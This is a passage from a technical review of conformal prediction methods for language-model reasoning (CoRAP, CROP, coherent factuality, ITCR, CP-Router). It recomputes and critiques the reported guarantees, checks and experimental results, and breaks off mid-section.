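A grid with ten values for each threshold already has 1,000 settings, but the tenfold increase worsens the result by less than one percentage point. A small calibration set worsens it much more.

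Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a less wasteful alternative, fixed-sequence testing. The user orders the settings from most to least likely to be safe, tests each at the full level ε, and stops at the first that fails. No correction is necessary, so the limit in the table's first row applies to every setting in the sequence. However, the user must choose the order without looking at the calibration data, and settings of three interacting thresholds have no natural order. Quach and colleagues use part of their calibration data to find a promising order and test on the rest. If half of the 1,500 examples went to ordering, a setting could still pass with failures on 28.4% of the remaining 750, a higher limit than Bonferroni allows with 100 settings.

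The guarantee holds simultaneously for every setting that passes the test, so the user can choose among them by set size on the same calibration data without invalidating the test.

If no setting passes, the procedure abstains, which can happen even when a safe setting exists. A setting with a true failure rate of 27% is within the 30% target, but it would record 398 or fewer failures in only about a third of calibration sets. When the procedure abstains, the user gets no calibrated sets for any question. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) presents a sampling method that instead abstains on individual inputs, when its stopping rule requires more samples than the budget allows. The paper reports lower abstention rates than conformal language modeling, with set sizes that are competitive at higher error levels. The method could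 in principle use CoRAP's definition of success, since the definition only changes which samples count as acceptable.

### What the coverage theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.1 in the paper gives the guarantee for CoRAP. It assumes that the calibration examples and the new question are independent draws from one distribution, and that the randomness in sampling is independent across questions. The user fixes the model, the grid, α and ε, and applies any test that controls the family-wise error rate at ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of the calibration set, every setting that passes has an expected loss of at most α.

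With α = 0.3 and ε = 0.2, at least four out of five calibration sets lead to a system with a long-run failure rate of 30% or less (or to abstention). The theorem doesn't limit the failure rate for the remaining fifth, so it guarantees coverage of only 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% when averaged over both calibration sets and questions. An unlucky calibration set would usually exceed the 30% target only slightly, so real coverage should be much closer to 70%.

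Tightening the second tolerance, ε, has only a small downside, so a user has little reason to accept an 80% guarantee instead of a 95% one. Lowering ε from 0.2 to 0.05 on the grid of 100 settings reduces the number of failures allowed from 398 to 391. When Li, Zhao and Huai lowered ε from 0.8 to 0.2 with one model, the average set grew from 2.53 to 2.78 traces on CLEVR-Math and from 5.85 to 6.53 on ScienceQA.

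As with conformal language modeling, the guarantee does not extend to individual members of the set. The user also cannot run the published check to tell sound traces from bad ones, because the check compares each trace with a reference solution, which exists only for calibration questions.

### The experiments

Li, Zhao and Huai tested three vision-language models, which answer questions about images: LMM-R1 with 3 billion parameters, R1-Onevision with 7 billion, and LLaVA-CoT with 11 billion. They used two datasets that come with written reference solutions. CLEVR-Math has simple arithmetic questions about pictures of coloured spheres, cubes and cylinders, and ScienceQA has questions from natural science, social science and language courses. They used 100 test questions, took at most 16 samples per question, and averaged the results over eight trials.

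With LMM-R1, the average loss stayed below the target on both ScienceQA and CLEVR-Math at error levels (α) of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. LLaVA-CoT met the same three targets on ScienceQA. On CLEVR-Math at α = 0.4, LMM-R1's sets averaged 2.76 traces, compared with 5.00 for the baseline, CP-Router. CP-Router's loss also exceeded the target in several settings.

For R1-Onevision on CLEVR-Math, the error levels were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. At 0.7, the method's sets averaged 1.175 traces, against 2.575 for CP-Router. However, that error level allows the sets to fail on 70% of questions, so a system that returned a single trace and was right 30% of the time would meet the target. Such a system would be too unreliable to use for answers, but the error level is still a fair test of whether the calibration works.

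On ScienceQA with α = 0.3, the loss stayed below the target as the calibration set grew from 300 to 1,500 examples, and it became steadier. The size of the prediction sets barely changed. In a separate experiment with α = 0.6, increasing the sampling budget made the prediction sets larger at first, but their size levelled off once the stopping rule, rather than the budget, limited sampling. The loss fluctuated near the target.

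These results are consistent with the theorem but are weak evidence for it. To check the 1 − ε part of the guarantee, Li, Zhao and Huai report how often the risk stayed within the target. At ε = 0.2, this rate is 0.875 on both datasets, and the error bars match seven successes in eight trials. The exact 95% confidence interval for that result is 47% to nearly 100%. A procedure that stayed within its target only 60% of the time would still succeed in at least seven of eight trials about one time in nine.

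With 100 test questions, each trial is also noisy. A setting with a true failure rate of 27% would show more than 30 failures about one time in five by chance. At ε = 0.4, the risk stayed within its target in 0.625 of trials, or five out of eight. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that Bonferroni usually produces far fewer errors than it allows, so three violations in eight could reflect this noise or a less conservative correction. Several hundred repeated splits with larger test sets would show which, and the team could store and reuse the samples instead of running the model again. Quach and colleagues averaged their results over 100 trials.

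The calibration examples came from the training corpus and the test questions from the test set. The theorem also applies only if these two collections are alike and the models had not already learned the calibration questions during training. A model that had seen those questions would fail on fewer of them, so thresholds too lenient for new questions would pass the calibration test.

The comparison with *CP-Router* shows less than it appears to. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) designed CP-Router to decide whether a question needs a reasoning model, and its guarantee concerns the correct label on a multiple-choice question. It has no admission check. When its sets exceed α on CoRAP's loss, the result does not contradict CP-Router's guarantee, because the method was not designed to control that loss.

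Conformal language modeling would be a better baseline because, with CoRAP's definition of success, it would control the same loss with the same test. Comparing them this way would show whether the answer-level stopping condition produces smaller sets, and what CoRAP loses by keeping duplicates. Until then, the result of 2.76 against 5.00 mainly shows that a method calibrated for a stricter loss beats one that was not.

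All three models also work with images, and Li, Zhao and Huai name text-only models as an important next step. The theorem would still hold for those models, but the set sizes might differ, because reasoning models on hard mathematics write much longer traces and their samples often agree with one another.

### What the admission check measures

The guarantee's meaning depends on the check that decides which traces pass. In these experiments, a trace passes if its ROUGE-L score against the reference solution is above 0.2. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, the score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total length of the two texts. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of methods for detecting false statements by language models, notes that such scores capture overlapping words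 more than meaning.

The divisor question shows how far this can be from checking logic. Take this as the reference solution:

"360 is 2 cubed times 3 squared times 5 so it has 4 times 3 times 2 divisors"

Now compare two traces that both lead to the answer 24:

| Trace | Sound? | Longest shared sequence | ROUGE-L | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "360 has 3 prime factors so it has 4 times 3 times 2 times 1 divisors" | no | 11 words | 0.65 | yes |
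| "List the pairs 1 360 2 180 3 120 4 90 5 72 6 60 8 45 9 40 10 36 12 30 15 24 18 20 making 12 pairs" | yes | 4 words | 0.17 | no |

The first trace, the factorial argument, passes the check easily because it shares most of its wording with the correct solution. The second lists all twelve pairs of numbers that multiply to 360, which is a valid way to count 24 divisors, but it scores below 0.2 because its wording is different. The example is contrived, and the 0.2 cut-off may work better on short descriptions of coloured shapes, where most correct solutions follow the same steps. But the score still does not distinguish a valid inference from an invalid one with similar wording.

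The score also penalizes long traces. A trace at least nine times as long as the reference cannot score above 0.2, even if it contains the entire reference word for word. Reference solutions are often a few sentences long, while a reasoning model can write thousands of words, including false starts and repeated checks. On such traces the check would mostly measure brevity. Dividing only by the length of the reference would instead favor long traces, because a long enough trace will contain most common words in a suitable order.

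Evidence from question answering supports the worry. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that using ROUGE to measure factual correctness leads to systematic errors, both accepting false answers and rejecting correct ones. Methods for detecting false answers also looked much better under ROUGE than under measures closer to human judgement. The paper did not examine reasoning traces, where similar wording is probably an even weaker sign of validity, since changing one number or dropping a "not" can break an argument while leaving almost every word in place.

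Quach and colleagues had also used ROUGE-L to decide which outputs were acceptable. They chose cut-offs of 0.35 for news summaries and 0.4 for individual sentences after checking examples by hand. A summary that shares much of its wording with a human summary probably covers the same events. Shared wording is much weaker evidence that two pieces of reasoning match in substance, and CoRAP uses a lower cut-off, which Li, Zhao and Huai say they chose empirically.

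When the check admits unsound traces, the reported coverage is too high. If the formal failure rate is 30%, and a quarter of the successful sets count as successful only because of an unsound trace, then only 52.5% of sets contain a sound argument for the right answer. The theorem still holds because it applies to the loss as the user defined it.

Li, Zhao and Huai reply that other verifiers can replace ROUGE-L. They are right, and this is a strength of the approach, because the proof requires only that each calibration question yields a loss of 0 or 1, independently of the others. A team could use human experts, a panel of models like the one in *Reasoning Jury*, or a formal proof checker. Some methods go further and certify individual steps of a trace.

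Using experts to verify the reasoning would be expensive, however. Calibration with 1,500 examples and 16 samples per example produces up to 24,000 traces, although the team can skip those with wrong answers. With 300 examples the maximum is 4,800 traces, but the limit on failures falls to 22.3%. A strict verifier also makes success rarer. If only 65% of questions yield a sound trace with a correct answer within 16 samples, the procedure will almost always abstain at α = 0.3. The published set sizes are therefore a poor guide to how large the sets would be under a check of logical validity.

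A cheaper option is to keep an automatic check and have experts grade a random sample of the traces it accepts. The share of unsound traces in that sample would roughly indicate how much to discount the reported coverage. For now, the results are best described as coverage of a correct answer with a trace that resembles the reference.

### Tracing coverage back to the training data

Li, Zhao and Huai also try to explain why a set covers a particular question. They start with a question on which the original model's set fails, and look for training examples that would fix the failure if used to fine-tune the model. They assign a group of examples a value of 1 if a model trained on that group, with its own calibrated thresholds, produces a successful set, and 0 otherwise.

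They divide the credit with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The training examples are added one at a time in a random order. An example gains a point if adding it changes the set's value from 0 to 1, and loses a point if adding it changes the value from 1 to 0. Its Shapley value is its average score over all possible orders.

Suppose there are three examples, and the model succeeds only if it trains on example A together with B or C (or both). The examples can be added in six possible orders. A completes a successful group in four of them, and B and C each do so in one. The Shapley values are therefore 4/6 (about 0.67) for A and 1/6 (about 0.17) each for B and C, which add up to 1.

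There are far too many orders to try them all, so the team samples 256 and estimates each value with a lower confidence bound. The procedure selects examples until their lower bounds add up to at least 1 − α. It then does the same with the individual reasoning steps in those examples to find which steps matter. The paper's Theorem 3.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled orders, a model trained only on the selected examples has an expected loss of at most α + ξ on the questions where the original model failed. The experiments use δ = 0.25.

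This theorem needs more assumptions than the first. One is that removing a group of examples lowers the value by at most the sum of their Shapley values plus ξ. Examples that only work in combination violate this unless ξ is large. In the case above, with α = 0.4, the selection rule requires a total of 0.6. A alone has 0.67, so even with exact Shapley values the procedure would select only A. But a model trained on A alone still fails. Removing B and C lowers the value from 1 to 0, while their Shapley values add up to only 0.33, so ξ would have to be at least 0.67. The theorem's bound on the loss is then 1.07, which is too large to guarantee anything. Such combinations are plausible in training data, for instance when one example teaches a concept and another teaches how to apply it.

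The proof also assumes that the calibrated thresholds are valid for every group of training examples that the procedure evaluates. At the default ε, Theorem 3.1 gives each group's thresholds at least an 80% chance of being valid, but it does not show that they are all valid at once. Sampling 256 orders can involve thousands of groups.

The Shapley estimates may also be imprecise. With 100 examples, 256 sampled orders and δ = 0.25, a standard bound gives a margin of about 0.23 on each Shapley value. A group of 100 is realistic for CLEVR-Math, where the team split the training data into as many as 300 groups, or roughly 110 examples per group, and ran the full estimation on only one group. At α = 0.5, the highest-ranked example had an average Shapley value of 0.433 with LMM-R1 and 0.356 with R1-Onevision. Subtracting the margin leaves about 0.20 and 0.13, but the selection rule requires a total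 of 0.5.

More examples would not easily close the gap. Even if a second example also had a value of 0.433, the two lower bounds would add up to only 0.41. The two examples would account for 0.87 of the total credit of 1, leaving too little for a third to exceed its margin unless others have negative values. This calculation uses averages, and single trials could have higher top values. A bound that used the observed variance would also be somewhat tighter. But with these settings, it would often be hard to reach the target using the rule the theorem relies on.

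The estimates for reasoning steps are more precise than those for examples because there are fewer steps. With ten steps, the margin shrinks to about 0.19. The top step had an average value of 0.739 with LMM-R1 and 0.589 with R1-Onevision, so the lower bounds would be 0.55 and 0.40. At α = 0.5, the top step alone satisfies the rule at the LMM-R1 bound, but the R1-Onevision bound requires another step.

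The team used influence functions to estimate how training on a given example would shift a model's parameters, then applied the estimated shift to the part of the model that selects the next word. This makes the method computationally practical because it avoids retraining a model for each group. However, the experiments tested the approximately updated model, while the theorem applies to one actually trained on the selected examples.

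The selected examples repaired most of the failures. For training examples, the success rate was 0.833 with LMM-R1 and 1.000 with R1-Onevision. For reasoning steps, it was 0.875 and 0.750 respectively. The target was 0.75 throughout, which the last figure only just meets. Judging by the error bars, each of the three lower rates probably comes from six to eight trials, too few to confirm a 75% guarantee. The advantage over random selection, which never succeeded, is much clearer. When a set fails, a developer could reasonably use the ranking to find training examples worth inspecting, then retrain and recalibrate the model to see whether those examples make a difference.

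## Certifying the steps of a reasoning trace

CoRAP accepts or rejects a reasoning trace as a whole, so an error in the last line has the same effect as one in the first. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the correct steps that rejecting a whole trace discards. A model was asked how many of 341 trading cards Becca owns, given that she has 12 more than Smendrick, who has three times as many as PJ. The first 14 of the model's 16 steps correctly find that PJ has 47 cards and Smendrick has 141. Step 15 then miscalculates 3 × 47 + 12 as 147 instead of 153, and step 16 repeats the wrong number.

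Anyone repairing this trace could keep the first 14 steps if they knew the reliable part ended there. Conformal methods can estimate that point with a stated error rate. Some certify an unbroken run of steps from the start, some certify a selection of claims together with their premises, and others certify whatever the model had written when the procedure stopped it.

### The longest prefix under a threshold

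Cheung and colleagues call their method CROP, for Conformal Reasoning Output Prefixes. It starts from a risk score for every step, which is high when the step looks wrong. CROP keeps steps from the start of the trace until one scores above a threshold λ, then withholds that step and everything after it. The guarantee concerns a single event:

P(the returned prefix contains a step labelled wrong) ≤ α.

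To set λ, the user needs n finished traces with labelled steps. For each value on a grid fixed in advance, the user counts the calibration traces whose prefix would contain an error, F(λ), and picks the largest value that satisfies

(1 + F(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Raising λ never shortens a prefix, so any error already in the prefix stays there and F(λ) never falls. CROP can therefore calibrate one threshold directly, without Learn Then Test. Each trace has a breaking point, the highest risk score among the steps up to and including its first error. The trace's prefix contains an error exactly when λ is at or above this breaking point. If the traces are exchangeable, the ranking argument from split conformal prediction applies to the breaking points and gives the bound.

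With 99 calibration traces and α = 0.05, at most four prefixes may contain an error. Suppose the count is two at λ = 0.20, four at 0.30 and seven at 0.40, so the threshold is 0.30. Here is a faulty trace for the divisor question, with invented risk scores:

| Step | Text | Sound? | Risk | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 | yes | 0.03 | yes |
| 2 | A divisor has 4 possible powers of 2 | yes | 0.08 | yes |
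| 3 | It has 3 possible powers of 3 | yes | 0.22 | yes |
| 4 | It has 1 possible power of 5 | no, it has 2 | 0.64 | no |
| 5 | 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 | inherits the error | 0.12 | no |
| 6 | So 360 has 12 divisors | inherits the error | 0.10 | no |

CROP returns steps 1 to 3. A threshold of 0.20 would have withheld step 3, even though that step is correct. The breaking point is 0.64, the score of step 4. No later step scores higher, so any threshold of 0.64 or higher would admit the whole trace. Steps 5 and 6 have low scores because each follows from the line before it. A filter that judged each step by its own score would keep them, but CROP drops them because they come after step 4.

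### How much of a trace CROP keeps

Cheung and colleagues tested CROP on six collections of reasoning traces, with step labels from programs, stronger models or people. One of their risk scores came from a process reward model, which is a model trained to judge each step of a solution. They compared it with random numbers and with a classifier that used only surface features such as length, punctuation and position. A combined score added surface features and confidence signals from Llama-3.1-8B to the reward model's output. At α = 0.05, CROP kept these average shares of each trace:

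| Dataset | Random | Surface features | Reward model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 62.0% | 77.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| GSM8K | 27.2% | 39.8% | 81.7% | 63.1% |
| ProcessBench | 9.8% | 10.6% | 46.7% | 42.4% |
| Math-Shepherd | 2.5% | 7.8% | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| PRMBench | 8.7% | 16.2% | 4.8% | 21.8% |
| PRM800K | 20.5% | 89.0% | 67.2% | 89.5% |

The average share of prefixes containing an error never exceeded 5.4%, even with random scores. But the random column shows how much of the retained length is due to easy data. Only 8.3% of the arithmetic test traces contained any error, so random scores were enough to keep 62% of the steps. At α = 0.10, CROP kept every arithmetic trace in full because the target allowed more errors than the traces contained. A certificate at that level therefore gives the user no information about a particular trace. On PRM800K, surface features did almost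 as well as the combined score, which suggests that errors there are recognisable from their form or position.

A score that ranks errors better can still produce shorter prefixes. On GSM8K, the chance that a random wrong step scored higher than a random correct one was 0.866 for the reward model and 0.881 for the combined score. Yet the certified prefixes covered 82% of each trace with the reward model and only 63% with the combined score. A prefix ends early if even one correct step near the start gets a high score. Cheung and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a verifier by the length of its certified prefixes.

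The 5% target is an average over traces with and without errors. Among arithmetic and GSM8K traces that contained an error, the returned prefix included it in about 30% to 38% of cases, depending on where the error fell. For traces of ten or more steps, 9.7% of prefixes contained an error, as did 7.3% for the hardest arithmetic problems. Large reasoning models often write far longer traces than these, so a user would need long traces in the calibration set, and preferably a separate threshold for them.

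In these tests, CROP kept modestly more steps than a rule that accepted or rejected entire traces. With the same risk scores and α = 0.05, CROP kept 97.2% of arithmetic steps and 81.6% of GSM8K steps, while the whole-trace rule kept 95.8% and 77.9%. Most traces had no errors, so certifying part of a trace could add little. At α = 0.025, the two rules did not differ reliably on GSM8K.

Cheung and colleagues also gave the prefixes to four small open models and asked them to finish the solution. They compared this with giving the model the question alone, the full trace, or the full trace only when the whole-trace rule accepted it. CROP beat the best alternative in five of eight combinations of model and dataset. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, reached 85.0% on arithmetic with the CROP prefix and 78.8% with the best alternative. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 1.2 points lower with CROP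 than with its best alternative on both datasets.

These gains depended on where the prefix ended. When the original trace contained an error, accuracy was about six points higher than with the question alone if the prefix stopped at or before the error, but 20 points lower if it ran past the error.

The repair prompts also asked for no more than three or four short lines of reasoning. In all four of the paper's worked examples of a successful repair, the model reached its output limit of 160 or 192 tokens when given only the question. A prefix supplies steps the model would otherwise have no room to write, so some of the gain would probably disappear if the repair model could reason at length.

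### Keeping a claim only with its premises

CROP discards everything after the first suspicious step, including later steps that do not depend on it. An earlier method, from *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024), avoids this by splitting a response into claims, scoring each one and removing those that score badly. It calibrates the threshold so that all the remaining claims are true with probability at least 1 − α. This works for a biography, where a birthplace and a job title can each stand alone, but deleting a line from an argument can leave later lines without support.

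*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, which requires each claim to be deducible from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. The method uses a language model to build a dependency graph, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that depend on it. It keeps the claims whose risk is at or below the threshold, then removes any claim that depends, directly or indirectly, on one that was dropped.

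In the experiments, the basic risk score is the share of five alternative responses that do not contain the claim. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 0.4:

| Claim | Rests on | Risk | Independent filter | Coherent filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 | the question | 0 | keep | keep |
| 2. The powers of 2, 3 and 5 in a divisor have 4, 3 and 2 options | 1 | 0.6 | drop | drop |
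| 3. Multiplying these three numbers gives 24 divisors | 2 | 0.2 | keep | drop |
| 4. Half of the 24 divisors are odd | 3 | 0.8 | drop | drop |
| 5. The largest odd divisor is 3² × 5 = 45 | 1 | 0.2 | keep | keep |

The independent filter keeps only true claims, but one of them, claim 3, multiplies "these three numbers" after the filter has removed the numbers. The coherent filter also drops claim 3. At a threshold of 0.6, both filters would keep claims 1, 2, 3 and 5. A prefix rule at 0.6 would stop before claim 4, which is false because only 6 of the 24 divisors are odd. It would therefore lose claim 5 too, even though claim 5 does not depend on claim 4.

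Calibration again relies on nesting, because raising the threshold only adds claims. For each calibration response, the user finds the lowest threshold at which the kept claims stop being coherent, then applies the split conformal rule to these thresholds. If annotators judge the coherence of the kept claims directly, coverage needs only exchangeability and holds even when the graphs are wrong. Annotators can do less work by instead judging whether each claim would be true if its premises in the graph were true. With these labels, a gap in the argument can go undetected if the graph is missing an arrow.

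Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated with the labels that were easier to obtain and checked the results against direct human judgements on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their coherent filter met its coverage targets, whereas independent filtering fell short. At 90% coverage, the coherent filter kept close to 80% of the claims. However, at α = 0.10, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer. The reasoning in the rest was sound but did not reach a solution.

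The premises left after filtering helped the model on a second attempt. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered output back to the model and asked it to fill in what was missing. At α = 0.05, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% with coherent filtering, but only to 26% with independent filtering. At α = 0.15, where filtering is lighter, the error rates were 14% and 19%, respectively.

The graphs may be hard to obtain for large reasoning models. The first ten graphs that GPT-4o drew all met the formal requirements, but only four of the first ten from Llama-3.1-70B did. GPT-4o also struggled with responses that contained many claims. The main experiments used GPT-4 responses, which are much shorter than the traces of a large reasoning model.

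### Stopping the model while it writes

Both methods above wait for the model to finish. Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning (ITCR), which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, introduced, instead scores the unfinished reasoning graph each time the model adds to it. When the score passes a threshold τ, the procedure stops the model and returns the last graph that was still below it. The score has two parts:

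S = learned risk of the graph so far + c × number of claims.

A small classifier estimates the risk from the shape of the graph and the scores of its claims. The penalty c must be large enough that S never falls when the graph grows.

Calibration remains valid even though the procedure changes what the model produces, as long as the threshold τ decides only where to stop. For a given question and set of random draws, the model would write the same steps in the same order whatever the threshold, so each faulty trace has a fixed first error and a fixed score at that point. The user computes these scores from complete calibration traces and sets τ low enough that the model rarely reaches its first error before stopping.

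If 99 calibration traces contain errors and α = 0.10, τ is the 10th smallest of their scores. A new faulty trace then has a 10/100 probability of scoring at or below τ when its first error appears. (The paper's appendix has "largest" where the proof requires "smallest".) Because S never falls, a trace that has crossed the threshold cannot become acceptable again.

Stopping early therefore gives the same text as writing the whole trace and cutting it at that point, but uses less computation. CROP could also run during generation, provided its risk scores use only the steps written so far.

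The bound applies among traces that contain an error, since ITCR calibrates only on those. CROP's bound covers all traces, which is why its prefixes could include the error in about a third of the faulty ones and still meet the 5% target. ITCR's stricter condition is probably one reason it keeps less text. These are its averages over 100 random splits at α = 0.10:

| Dataset | Outputs with no false claim | Claims kept |
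|---|---|---|
| MATH | 90.8% | 34.8% |
| GSM8K | 92.1% | 26.9% |
| World-knowledge questions | 89.9% | 25.3% |

At α = 0.05, the kept shares fell to 22%, 18% and 14%. A baseline that scored claims individually missed the 90% target on all three datasets, with coverage of 62%, 70% and 87%. Wang and colleagues chose the penalty c using the calibration traces, but the proof requires a score fixed beforehand. Choosing c on separate data would remove this problem.

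In the experiments on final answers, the model instead rewrote the current step and continued when the score indicated high risk. The text after a rewrite depends on the threshold and never appeared in the calibration traces, so the proof for stopping does not cover it. To get a guarantee, a user could run the whole procedure, including the rewriting, on calibration questions at several thresholds, then apply Learn Then Test. This would require new labels for each threshold.

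Wang and colleagues report that ITCR improves reasoning accuracy by 18.77% on average. The figure is actually the share of wrong answers that the method corrected minus the share of right answers that it spoiled, averaged over six comparisons. This is not the change in accuracy, because each share is taken of its own group and not of all the questions. If half the original answers were right, for example, accuracy would change by only half the reported figure. The published GSM8K percentages can be converted back into numbers of right answers:

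| Model | Questions | Before | After ITCR | After post-hoc pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 500 | 257 | 320 | 106 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 50 | 23 | 29 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50 | 33 | 28 | 10 |

The paper reports a gain of 13 points for the DeepSeek model, but the number of right answers fell by five. ITCR still did better than post-hoc pruning with all three models, and it used 1% to 8% fewer tokens. The Llama result, where accuracy rose from 51% to 64%, is the most informative because of its sample size.

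Even that result calls for caution. Starting accuracy was low for school arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues judged answers against a reference that they describe as coming from "randomized rethinking", so their counts may differ from those based on an answer key. The improvement could also come mainly from rewriting steps, regardless of which ones are chosen. Comparing the method with rewriting randomly chosen steps would show how much the calibrated threshold contributes.

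### Labels, strict thresholds and empty certificates

The methods also differ in how much they ask of annotators and what they discard when the threshold is strict:

| Method | Calibration labels | What a strict threshold discards |
|---|---|---|
| CROP | The position of the first error, or "none" | Every step from the first high score onwards |
| Coherent factuality | A verdict on each claim given its premises, plus a graph | Risky claims and everything that rests on them |
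| ITCR | Verdicts on claims and a graph, plus separate labelled traces to train the risk score | The rest of the trace, usually including the answer |

CROP needs the least annotation to calibrate, because annotators can stop reading at the first error. This matters when a trace runs to thousands of words and the annotators are experts. The graph methods need more labels, which are worth collecting when arguments branch. But 45 of the 50 GSM8K traces that Wang and colleagues examined were simple chains in which each step depended on the one before. On MATH, by contrast, Rubin-Toles and colleagues kept more claims at most error levels with a real dependency graph than with a simple chain.

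All three methods count an empty result as a success because it contains no false claim, whereas an empty prediction set over answers is a failure. A short certificate indicates uncertainty, as a large prediction set does. Because a system could meet any coverage target by certifying nothing, coverage should always be reported with the share of text kept and the share of empty results.

At α = 0.05, CROP never returned an empty prefix for the arithmetic traces, but it did for 6.4% of the GSM8K traces. When Wang and colleagues applied Rubin-Toles's method to world-knowledge questions, it kept 17% of claims on average and removed every claim from many responses. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) also criticise existing conformal filters for discarding many true claims in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Response*.

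An empty certificate means that the first step could not be certified from its risk score at the chosen error level, though the step may still be correct. A small calibration set can also be the cause. With fewer than 19 calibration traces and α = 0.05, CROP returns an empty prefix for every question.

If losing correct steps is the greater worry, ITCR has a "no-miss" target, which keeps every correct claim with probability at least 1 − α. At α = 0.10, it left an average of about 0.5 false claims per trace. This could suit a reviewer who will check every line anyway, but it does not certify that the remaining claims are true.

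### When valid steps do not explain the answer

A trace can be correct without being faithful, because it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A model could answer 24 because the divisor question was in its training data, and then write a correct factorisation. Every step would be valid, but the trace would be a poor guide to how the model will handle a new number. Cheung and colleagues state that CROP does not certify faithfulness. The other two methods don't either, since their labels record only whether claims are correct and supported.

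The trading-card problem is a small example of the gap. Cheung and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the 14 correct steps from a trace written by a model of the same family, leaving out the faulty calculation and the wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B made the same mistake, calculating 3 × 47 + 12 as 147, although it reached the correct 153 when it saw only the question. It cannot have copied the mistake from the withheld text, and the 14 valid steps did not prevent it.

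On arithmetic problems where the original answer was wrong, Llama repeated that answer 32% of the time when given the CROP prefix and 13% of the time when given only the question. Some of those prefixes still contained the error, which probably explains part of the difference. Because these results come from new runs, they are only indirect evidence about how the original model reached its answer.

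A direct test would change a certified step and have the original model finish the trace many times. If 3² were changed to 3³, the answer of a model that relied on that line should move from 24 towards 32. An answer that stayed at 24 would suggest that the line had little influence, unless the model had corrected the change. The tester would need to read the continuations to check for corrections. None of the three papers reports such a test.

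## Using calibrated uncertainty to stop, switch models or abstain

A service can use a calibrated signal to send hard questions to a more expensive model, cut a reasoning trace short, or withhold an answer that is too likely to be wrong. Each decision produces its own kind of error, and coverage is usually the wrong measure of it. If a system answers 200 of 1,000 questions by itself and gets 40 of them wrong, the error is 4% of all questions but 20% of the answers it gave. A user who receives one of those answers needs to know the 20%. Anyone who can distort the signal can also distort the decision based on it.

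### Switching to a reasoning model

Su and colleagues' CP-Router, the baseline in the CoRAP experiments, first runs a cheaper language model on a multiple-choice question and builds a LAC set from its probabilities for the options. If the set holds one option, the system returns that model's answer, and if it holds more, the reasoning model answers instead. The divisor question, with the set {18, 24}, would go to the reasoning model.

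Su and colleagues' pseudocode keeps a question on the cheap model whenever the set size is at or below a cut-off. With a cut-off of one, this includes questions with empty sets, which LAC can return when no option stands out. An implementation should send those questions to the reasoning model, since the cheap model is especially unsure about them.

The user does not choose the error level α. CP-Router tries a grid of values and picks the one that maximises a criterion called full and binary entropy (FBE):

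FBE = 3 × H(set size) + H(one option or not),

where H is entropy, which is high when the cases are evenly spread. Here is an invented example with two candidate levels:

| α | One option | Two | Three | Four | FBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 60% | 3.30 |
| 0.20 | 30% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 4.67 |

CP-Router would pick α = 0.20, because at that value the set sizes separate easy questions from hard ones. The criterion doesn't include accuracy, so α no longer represents a failure rate that anyone has accepted. The search also uses the prediction sets of the test questions, whereas the coverage proof requires α to be fixed beforehand. Choosing α on a separate batch of questions would meet this requirement, and those questions would not need known answers.

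Su and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-14B with a reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Token savings are relative to sending every question to the reasoning model:

| Benchmark | Cheap model | Reasoning model | CP-Router | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 46.9% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 22.8% |
| High-school maths | 31.5% | 84.3% | 84.7% | 7.3% |
| College maths | 36.2% | 83.8% | 82.5% | 7.5% |
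| LogiQA (logic) | 44.9% | 59.9% | 59.5% | 21.7% |
| GPQA | 25.2% | 44.0% | 44.7% | 7.9% |
| STEM questions | 30.4% | 79.0% | 77.3% | 7.5% |
| Chinese chemistry | 82.1% | 71.6% | 82.9% | 68.0% |

Accuracy was within two points of the reasoning model's or higher, but the saving was below 8% on four of the seven benchmarks. The saving on chemistry was large because the cheaper model was more accurate there than the reasoning model.

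A simpler rule did nearly as well. Keeping a question on the cheap model whenever its top option probability reached 0.7 saved 20.8% of the tokens on elementary maths, with 92.1% accuracy. This is unsurprising, because LAC also builds its sets by applying a cut-off to option probabilities. The conformal step mostly automates the choice of cut-off.

For open-ended GSM8K questions, the non-reasoning model (Llama-3-8B) proposed four answers, and the team added "Others" as a fifth option. Accuracy was 77.9%, 1.1 points below the reasoning model, with 33% fewer tokens. The reported time savings are harder to interpret because total running time fell by 38% but average time per question fell by only 9.3%, which implies that the averages being compared were taken over different numbers of questions.

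### Why coverage does not bound the routed system's error

When CP-Router keeps a question and answers it wrongly, the prediction set has missed the correct answer. Coverage therefore limits these errors to a share α of all questions, provided α was fixed in advance. It gives a much weaker limit on the error rate among the kept questions:

P(wrong | kept) = P(wrong and kept) / P(kept) ≤ α / P(kept).

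With α = 0.20 and 30% of questions kept, the upper bound on the error rate among kept questions is 67%. The actual rate may be far lower, but coverage alone does not rule out a system that gets most of them wrong.

The questions passed on add a second source of error:

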